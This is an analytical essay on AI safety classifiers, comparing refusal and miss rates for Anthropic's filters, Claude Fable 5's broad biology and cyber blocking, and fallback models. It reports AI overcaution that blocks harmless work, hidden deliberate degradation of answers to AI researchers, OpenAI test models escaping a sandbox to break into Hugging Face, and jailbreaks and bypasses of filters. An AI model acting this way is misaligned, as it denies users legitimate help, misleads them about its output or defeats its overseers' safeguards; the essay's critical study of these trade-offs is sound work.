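The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38, although the two measure different things. The older figure is an increase in refused conversations for a filter against chemical weapons. The newer one is a total share of refused queries for a filter with a wider scope. If a typical conversation has five queries, and the refusals fall in different conversations, 0.05% of queries is 0.25% of conversations. The paper also gives production refusal rates for three other systems, including Anthropic's own reimplementation of the older design:

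| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then combined score | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 |

On these figures, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the older design and not by 87%. The final system also refuses more than the cascade without a probe, by about 140 requests per million, in return for an eightfold reduction in computing cost. Another version of the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents that cascade as the production system and gives its 0.036% as the headline rate. The cost of computing evidently influenced the operating point, and the cost formula for the two errors has no term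 for it. (Anthropic later chose a much wider setting for Claude Fable 5.)

The confusion between refusals and false alarms may predate the post. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and twofold since Claude Opus 4. Those ratios closely match the falls from 0.38 to 0.038 and from 0.073 to 0.038. This suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic was counting all refusals as false positives then too.

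### Who receives the refusals

A refusal rate for all traffic also includes requests that have almost no chance of triggering the filter, such as those for a poem or a spreadsheet formula, and these lower the average. Suppose that 5,000 out of a million requests (0.5%) are about biology, and that 500 of those are refused while no other requests are. The overall refusal rate is then 0.05%, but the rate for biology is 10%.

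A group's refusal rate is the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of refusals and divided by its share of traffic. Biology's rate would be 5% if it received only half the refusals, and 2.5% if it received all of them but made up 2% of traffic. Anthropic has not published the actual shares, but the 2025 experiments measured the effect for chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry and found that the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. That is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added in general traffic. On exam questions, the false-alarm rate rose with difficulty, from 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to 26.05% on the much more advanced ones in GPQA. A filter that rarely raises false alarms in general use could therefore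 seriously obstruct a working chemist.

The team attributed the GPQA result to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material. They found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry at the same level of robustness. The newer system may well do better for this reason. But its probe, which has more than half the weight in the final score, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments by the refusal rate on WildChat as a whole, usually 0.1%, which does not protect any particular group of requests. Adding a limit on the refusal rate for scientific questions would protect that group.

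Biologists outside the AI companies have measured how often routine research work is refused. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave 61 routine tasks adapted from published research to AI agents in 16 combinations of model and software. Refusals stopped the agents on 7% to 74% of attempts, depending on the combination, and Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest. Most refusals came from the providers' filters rather than the models. On 46 other tasks with a hidden hazard, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62%, and most combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

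These figures are compatible with the 0.05%, because the team chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary rather than a sample of what biologists ask. It also did not claim that an ideal agent would accept every task, and the results cover several companies' filters. But they do show that a low average can hide much higher refusal rates on some tasks. The problem is worse for agents, because a refusal at any step can end the whole task. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of refusal, 18% of tasks would fail.

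The burden of false alarms falls on a small group, so a developer can relieve much of it without changing the threshold for everyone. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions and monitors their use. It also let people whose conversations with Sonnet 4.5 were interrupted continue with the less capable Sonnet 4, which made each false alarm less disruptive. Neither measure does much for a student who needs the stronger model but has no institutional backing.

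### Misses from attackers, false alarms from samples

Anthropic cannot find missed harmful requests the way it finds refusals. In the worked example, five harmful requests get through among more than 999,000 harmless ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unblocked requests would probably contain none. Instead, the company pays people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Participants could earn up to $35,000. They made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts.

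The vulnerability rate is 0.0005%, a hundredth of the 0.05% refusal rate. The two rates measure different things, so this ratio doesn't show that the system wrongs ordinary users a hundred times as often as it helps attackers. The refusal rate counts single requests from the public, while the vulnerability rate is the number of successful methods divided by all the attempts that skilled people made to find them. If an attacker tries 10,000 prompts and finds one method that works, the rate looks tiny. But a false alarm normally affects one request, whereas the attacker can reuse the method until Anthropic notices and repairs the weakness.

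The vulnerability rate also depends on who is attacking, what they earn and how much feedback they get. Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that had no probe, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Similarly, the chemical-weapons system lasted five days in a public trial in February 2025 before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% success rate on synthetic attacks was little help in predicting how long that would take.

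The systems had so few vulnerabilities that even their ranking is uncertain. At the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000 attempts, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new design may well be more robust, but the vulnerability count alone is modest evidence of that.

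A test on labelled prompts can measure both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. Anthropic ran one on a separate classifier that flags harmful questions about nuclear weapons, using hundreds of synthetic prompts based on examples from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, some 80 would have been harmless, and zero false alarms among them would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%, which is far too high for a service with millions of users.

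Live traffic could supply better figures for at least one of the errors. Reviewers could label a few hundred randomly chosen refusals to estimate how many were false alarms, then group the results by subject to see which subjects had the most. Anthropic estimates misses by running slower, more accurate monitors on stored conversations, within its privacy limits, to find harmful exchanges that got past the live filter. Those estimates would have the same denominator as the refusal rate, but they would leave out any attack that also got past the monitors.

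## Claude Fable 5 and filters set to block harmless requests

Anthropic's weapons classifiers blocked about one request in 2,000 when the company tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The company set them much more broadly for Claude Fable 5 and warned users at launch that the classifiers would catch harmless requests.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, mainly for defending important software. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable fallback model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The fallback model was initially Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic described its answers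 in the launch post as "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

### Why the first biology filter was so broad

The biology filter barely separated dangerous questions from safe ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

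Anthropic had some evidence that failing to block a harmful request would be worse with this model than with earlier ones. The system card describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, but if the model can make up for a user's lack of specialist knowledge, it can do so for a malicious user too.

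The same result also makes a false alarm worse, because a researcher the filter blocks loses more help than before. Greater capability therefore doesn't automatically raise λ, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Anthropic's argument depends on the further claim that the worst possible harm has grown faster than the ordinary benefit. That is plausible for biological weapons, but the exercise doesn't test it.

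One defense of the filters depends on the release date, which the cost formula leaves out. With more time, Anthropic could have reduced both errors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) defends the decision by pointing out that otherwise everyone would have gone on using Opus 4.8 for everything. A biologist whose question is sent to Opus 4.8 instead is roughly as well off as she was before the launch, while most other users have a better model. This is a good reason to launch with a crude filter, but it gets weaker over time, because once a better filter is feasible, the alternative is Fable with that filter rather than no Fable at all. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

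Users quickly found absurd cases. Noqta reports that the disease researcher Mike Famulare triggered a fallback by typing "Hello", that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had the word "cancer" flagged, and that job titles such as "Application Security Architect" triggered the filter when people edited their CVs. These reports don't show how often such errors happened, but they suggest that some of the blocked requests had practically no chance of being harmful. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, acknowledged the problem, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

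### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates this for cybersecurity with a scale from benign requests to harmful ones. The filter blocks requests at the harmful end, such as building a chain of software exploits, and the ambiguous requests next to them, such as finding vulnerabilities, which a defender or an attacker might make. It also blocks the safety margin, which is the next band toward the benign end. Anthropic made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

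One of the margin's two purposes is to catch harmful requests that look almost harmless. For this purpose, the ordinary threshold rule applies, with a very high λ.

The margin's other purpose is to keep small bypasses from letting harmful requests through. Suppose only requests that score above 0.5 can do real harm, and a bypass lowers a request's score by 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then let through requests that should have scored up to 0.7, some of them harmful. A threshold of 0.2 would let through only requests that should have scored up to 0.4, which can't do real harm. A universal jailbreak would get past a margin of any width.

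This second purpose doesn't fit the threshold rule, which depends on how likely a single request is to be harmful. A buffer can include requests with no chance of being harmful, because its purpose is to keep the boundary away from the dangerous ones. This makes λ hard to infer from what Fable 5 blocks. The developer can also use the same reasoning to argue for a wider margin, however wide it already is, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

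Tests of the cyber filter suggest that the wide margin reduced misses. An automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. However, Anthropic built the attacker itself, and many of the tasks were simple. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to do several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a whole one.

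### What a false alarm costs when another model answers

The cost formula gives every false alarm a cost of one unit, which suits a refusal. A fallback usually costs less, because the user still gets an answer. Let f be the cost of a wrongful fallback as a fraction of the cost of a wrongful refusal. For a request that is harmful with probability p, flagging costs f(1 − p) on average and letting it through costs λp, so the rule becomes

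flag when p ≥ f / (f + λ).

With λ at 9,999, a filter that refuses should flag requests with at least a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If f is 0.1, that threshold drops to about one in 100,000. A developer that switches from refusals to fallbacks can therefore block many more harmless requests without changing its view of how bad a miss is. Part of Fable 5's wide margin may come from false alarms doing less harm, rather than from the developer worrying more about misses.

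The formula assumes that a harmful request does no damage once it reaches the weaker model. If the weaker model can give nearly the same help, flagging prevents little harm, and λ should count only the extra harm the stronger model makes possible. The design requires that Opus 4.8 be unable to complete the high-risk requests, and Axios reports that it lacks the reasoning ability to do so.

The value of f also depends on how the user accesses the model. The apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who use the Messages API get a refusal with a reason code unless they turn on fallback or write their own. Without fallback, the same classifier mistake leaves them with no answer. Rerouted requests still count toward the customer's bill, as The Decoder notes.

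When a filter blocks an agent, much of the harm comes from interrupting its task. LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, tested a later version, Fable 5.1, on biological data analysis and found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the analysis had started. In the median such run, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands before the block. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing the work.

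### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping people develop frontier language models, because Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. When someone asked for this kind of help, for example to build the infrastructure for a large training run, Fable 5 would still answer, but the user would not know that its help had been made less effective. The original system card listed changes to the prompt, adjustments to the model's internal activations and small amounts of extra training as ways to do this. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

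AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters for biology and security were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, whereas the hidden filter meant Lambert could no longer trust the model for professional work. Lambert also suspected that a measure that applied only to Anthropic's competitors had more to do with market position than with safety, and asked why the company hadn't used a classifier that downgrades the request openly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their research. Anthropic's card described a narrower target, but because the filter was hidden, nobody outside the company could check how narrow it was.

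Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Flagged AI-development requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", while invisible ones can be narrower and so can ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of invisible safeguards the wrong trade-off and apologised. Mowshowitz quotes another part of the statement, in which Anthropic warned that keeping the visible safeguards robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

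The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker learns from each notice which side of the boundary a request fell on, so a determined attacker can gradually locate the boundary. To compensate, the developer has to widen the filter until it also blocks some harmless requests. A hidden filter reveals much less, so it can stay close to the requests it is meant to catch.

But the comparison leaves out how hidden filters harm people they never flag. Those people now have to wonder whether a poor answer about machine learning was deliberate. Mowshowitz supposes that the hidden filter makes people anxious about 3% of their queries, and that a visible one would trigger on 0.3% of queries instead of 0.03%. With these invented figures, the hidden filter does more harm if one needless suspicion is at least a tenth as bad as one fallback. Users also can't report a false alarm if they don't know the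 filter was triggered, and Anthropic relies on reports of mistaken fallbacks to help tune its classifiers.

### Withdrawal and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both versions of the model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cyber filter and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that demonstrated an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

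Anthropic said the bypass had only reached the safety margin. The company gave less capable models the same work and found that several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how much more often.

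The 99% is recall for a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch the next one. The trade is also odd under the cost formula. If the requests that got through really were harmless, blocking them prevented no damage and could not justify any extra false alarms. The new classifier makes sense only if a miss does harm beyond what the attacker does with the answer. It plainly did here, since one minor bypass had led to every user losing access to the model for nearly three weeks.

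Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. It did report that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. It also proposed a way to settle such questions in future. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools
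- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The scale would in effect replace a single λ with different values for different misses. If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right, the bypass that led to the withdrawal should score low on the first criterion.

### How benchmarks counted the fallbacks

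Independent evaluators had to decide how to score questions that they put to Fable 5 but Opus 4.8 answered. Artificial Analysis (2026) turned fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, and on 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

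Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also gives results with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because the API refused so many biology and security questions. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) compares the two sets. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

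The GPQA scores with and without fallback also give a lower bound on the filter's false alarms. Only a refused question can change from right to wrong between the two scores, so the filter must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. It is reasonable to treat nearly all of those flags as false alarms, since these are exam questions. Each flagged question counted as wrong without fallback, but the flags lowered the score only slightly when fallback was on, because Opus 4.8 is also good at such questions.

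The scoring methods therefore assume different values of f, the loss from a wrongful fallback. Counting every refusal as a failure sets f to 1. Counting the substitute's answer sets it to the actual loss in accuracy, which may be close to zero on an exam and considerable on a long task. Artificial Analysis's method fairly represents what an app user receives, and Vals AI's stricter score shows what a developer without fallback receives, but neither measures Fable 5's abilities alone.

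Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where the filters brought in Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by two points on the combined score and by one point on the tasks it handled alone. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If each task counts equally, the three pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15%, so the 35% probably counts something else. The gap between the 22.8% and 17.6% pass rates doesn't isolate the effect of switching models, because the tasks that trigger the filters may be harder for any model.

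### A very low over-refusal rate with the filters on

The executive summary of the Fable 5 system card describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The detailed results support this. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests with the classifiers and model switching active, although it had switched the new filters off for Mythos 5.

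A model can get that score despite a filter that blocks almost all of biology if the test doesn't measure the filter's effect. The harmless prompts may include few questions about biology or hacking. Prompts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and got an answer may also have counted as answered, since Anthropic defines over-refusal as declining to engage and does not state how it treated fallbacks. Mythos 5, which has no such filters, refused 0.03% of the same prompts through the API, so the new filters had no visible effect on this test.

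In a small outside test from June, seconds0 gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects to Fable 5, and its filters blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filters blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology. With so few questions per subject, biology may have ranked above virology by chance, but filters that even roughly tracked danger should have blocked far fewer of the high-school questions. A reader looking for Fable 5's refusal rate on harmless questions could find either 0.01% or 36%, both from tests of the released product with its filters on.

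### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the rules behind the classifier, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms, school biology and some clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

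The change came after two months of complaints. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks, and a running joke about how much the model wouldn't discuss.

Part of the improvement depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. It defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. If a vaccine researcher asks an ordinary question about growing a virus and gets a response from Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, the classifier has worked as intended, but the researcher still experiences a false alarm because her request was harmless. Anthropic could therefore reduce false positives by its own definition and still block requests like hers just as often.

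Anthropic gave no miss rate for the update, writing only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. An 85% reduction in fallbacks is compatible with very different results. Suppose the launch filter produced 10,000 biology fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one produces 1,500. If those 1,500 include all 10 harmful requests, the update removed 8,500 false alarms without adding any misses. If they include only five, it removed 8,495 false alarms and added five misses. In the second case, the update is an improvement only if a miss is less than 1,699 times as bad as a false alarm, and a company that describes the harm as potentially catastrophic presumably considers a miss worse than that.

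Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving toward the harmful end, and the company also describes the new classifier as better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The first change alone would trade false alarms for misses, while the second could reduce both. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic is in a good position to find out, because it keeps all traffic on this class of model for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to reduce false positives. (That policy has had a cost for outside measurement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions.)

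### Percentages of different things

The Executive Brief's headline *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* combines two unrelated facts. Anthropic's 5% covers every kind of fallback, and the blocked greeting was one researcher's anecdote. Mowshowitz makes a smaller mistake by treating the 5% as a share of queries rather than sessions. Such mistakes are easy to make because the published figures for Fable 5 and its successor use several different denominators.

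| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, at launch | All Fable 5 sessions |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden AI-development limits would affect | All traffic |
| Under 0.1% | Organisations in which that traffic is concentrated | All organisations |
| About 8% | Tasks with a fallback | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index |
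| 2% | Tasks with a fallback | GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work |
| About 4% | Text that the fallback models wrote, for Fable 5.1 | Output tokens on Artificial Analysis's index |
| About 85% | Reduction in biology fallbacks in August | Biology fallbacks before the update |

A session counts toward the rate if any of its requests triggers a fallback. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, then fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean fallbacks on about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the 0.05% that the older weapons classifiers refused. The true figure could be well above or below this, since Anthropic has not published the number of requests per session and flags probably cluster in a few sessions.

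The AI-development limits could affect some organisations far more than the overall figure of 0.03% suggests. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations made an average number of requests, the limits would affect 30% of their requests. If they made ten times the average, the limits would affect 3%. Either share would matter a great deal to a laboratory that trains models. The estimate also applies only to the hidden version of the limits. Anthropic expected more false alarms from the visible replacement but gave no new percentage in its statement.

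The 85% cut applies to biology fallbacks, so the drop in total fallbacks could be much smaller. Suppose 2% of sessions involve biology and the launch filter flagged nearly all of them. Biology would then account for about two percentage points of the 5% of sessions that fell back. An 85% cut would lower those two points to 0.3 and the total to 3.3%, a reduction of about a third. A student who uses Fable 5 for biology would see far fewer fallbacks, but a programmer would see no change.

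### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September and kept the biology and cyber filters. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology or security. It again gives scores with and without help from the substitutes, which were now Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The two scores differed by about one point on the Vals Index. On SRE Bench, the filters brought in a substitute on 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

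Those percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 alone solved 28 of the 67 tasks on which no filter intervened (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks on which a substitute took part were solved (16%). Some of that gap may exist because the flagged tasks were harder. Even so, it is a reason not to assume from the GPQA result that a fallback barely lowers performance. These outside tests count fallbacks, so they don't measure how many harmful requests the August filter lets through.

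Anthropic has meanwhile relaxed the cyber rules for a weaker model, Opus 5. Its safeguards match Fable 5's, except that all users can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic justifies this partly by noting that Opus 5 is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds. The same request can therefore be allowed for one model and blocked for another, which makes sense if the harm from failing to block a dangerous request depends on how much the model could help an attacker.

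The filters remain in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for security and life-science research.

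## Security work, where a refusal can be the harm

Fable 5's cyber filter turns away some people who are trying to stop an attack. An analyst who finds a strange program on a hospital's server may paste the code into a chatbot and ask which weakness it exploits and whether the latest update would stop it. The program's author could ask the same questions to get around the update, and, as with the question about household cleaners, the wording alone can't show which of them is asking.

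### What the wording can settle

People can explain why they are asking, but an attacker can copy any explanation that works. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to hold passwords, download them and delete the audit logs. The models refused after one introductory explanation and complied after another, although the requested actions were the same.

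One proposal is to ignore the user's stated purpose and grade an answer by how much it would contribute to an attack. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little. Writing an exploit for whatever the scan finds contributes much more, and an answer that also finds targets and runs the exploit against them carries out nearly the whole attack. The other proposed criteria are the possible damage, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help.

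This is a sensible way to estimate how much harm each error does. It is less useful for estimating the probability that a particular requester is malicious, because the only relevant factor, frequency among legitimate users, describes requesters in general. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can split a job into requests that each look minor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

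The best-known case of a refusal hindering defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Bianco (2026) made it the main example in *The safety penalty*, arguing that model safeguards now get in the way of incident response. Bianco works for Talos, Cisco's threat research group, and was recounting Hugging Face's experience secondhand.

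According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, reconstruct the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. The agents had to send large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines.

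It is hard to tell how much harm the refusals did. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face says by how long. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours where such work usually takes days, so the delay can't have cancelled out the benefit of using AI. There is also no evidence that the delay let the intruder do more damage. The company saw an advantage in the switch, since no stolen credentials left its own systems, and it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

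Bianco argues more broadly that most organisations could not have made the switch. Hugging Face's business is running open-weight models, while a hospital or a school district would probably have gone back to reading logs by hand. That seems right, although Cisco has an interest in the conclusion because it sells security products. It is also one of the companies that can build OpenAI's less restricted models into their products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

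A formula that counts every false alarm as one unit of harm also works poorly in an emergency. If a miss is 200 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm, the model should refuse when the probability of malice is above about 0.5%. But suppose that refusing someone who is dealing with a break-in is 50 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm. A miss is then four times as bad as that refusal, and the model should refuse only if the probability of malice is at least 20%.

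### How often defenders meet refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Most of the researchers work outside the security industry, at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The models refused in 12.2% of the conversations overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 19.5%, GPT-4o in 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B in 6.6%.

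The models refused most often when the work resembled an attack, or at least sounded like one. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to break into, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the team removed those statements and tried the prompts again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer the same words on a second attempt. Still, claims of authority are sometimes tricks, and the drop suggests that these models treated them that way.

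Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases. On 200 replies that people also labelled, phrase matching flagged 50% as refusals and people found 35%, so the team calls its published rates upper bounds. The overall rate of 12.2% may still be about right, because phrase matching also missed some refusals. The two methods agreed on 80% of the sample, which implies that 65 of the 100 flagged replies were refusals, as were 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. If the same shares hold in the full set, where 12.2% of replies were flagged, the true rate is 0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5%, or about 12.3%. The comparisons between tasks are less secure, because phrase matching may fail more often on some subjects than on others.

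Every prompt in the set counts as harmless because it came from the competition. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds. A model with no information about the competition could reasonably refuse that request. The 12.2% therefore measures how often legitimate defenders fail to get help, not how often refusing was unreasonable given the information the models had.

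These models date from 2024, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across frontier models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests.

*Choose your fighter* reports a test in which Cisco Talos asked models to decide whether simulated network logs were real or synthetic, a task of almost no use to an attacker. Safeguards blocked Fable on 21 of 31 attempts, and Talos dropped it from the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every planned run at all six reasoning settings, so the task didn't make refusals inevitable. Fable's refusals were plainly false alarms, though 31 attempts at one task are a poor guide to its refusal rate on other security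 work.

Talos adds that its account was in Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals, and concludes that Fable was unusable even with relaxed safeguards. The test probably doesn't show this. Anthropic says the programme covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models until October 2026, so the relaxed safeguards may never have applied to Fable.

Anthropic's billing rules indirectly suggest that its cyber filter has a higher false-positive rate than its filters for biology, distillation and frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, customers of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pay for requests blocked in those three categories before any answer appears, but not for blocked cyber requests. The three categories had Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

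Refusals do more damage when no person is there to notice them. An analyst who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but an automated investigation may report that the job is complete while leaving a system exposed. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes how malicious code can be written to trigger an AI scanner's refusal, so that the model's false alarm causes the defender to miss the code.

### The case for refusing anyway

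A developer can accept all of this and still prefer to refuse. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of answering are spread over many legitimate users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Many blocked analysts lose an hour each, but one capable attacker who gets the right answer may cripple a company. Much defensive work also doesn't trigger the filters, since Anthropic's generally available models will review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts for anyone.

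The Hugging Face incident also supports the developers. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company was defending itself, and detecting an attack is not quite the same as stopping it. But if the claim is right, safeguards like those that hindered the investigation could have caught the intrusion.

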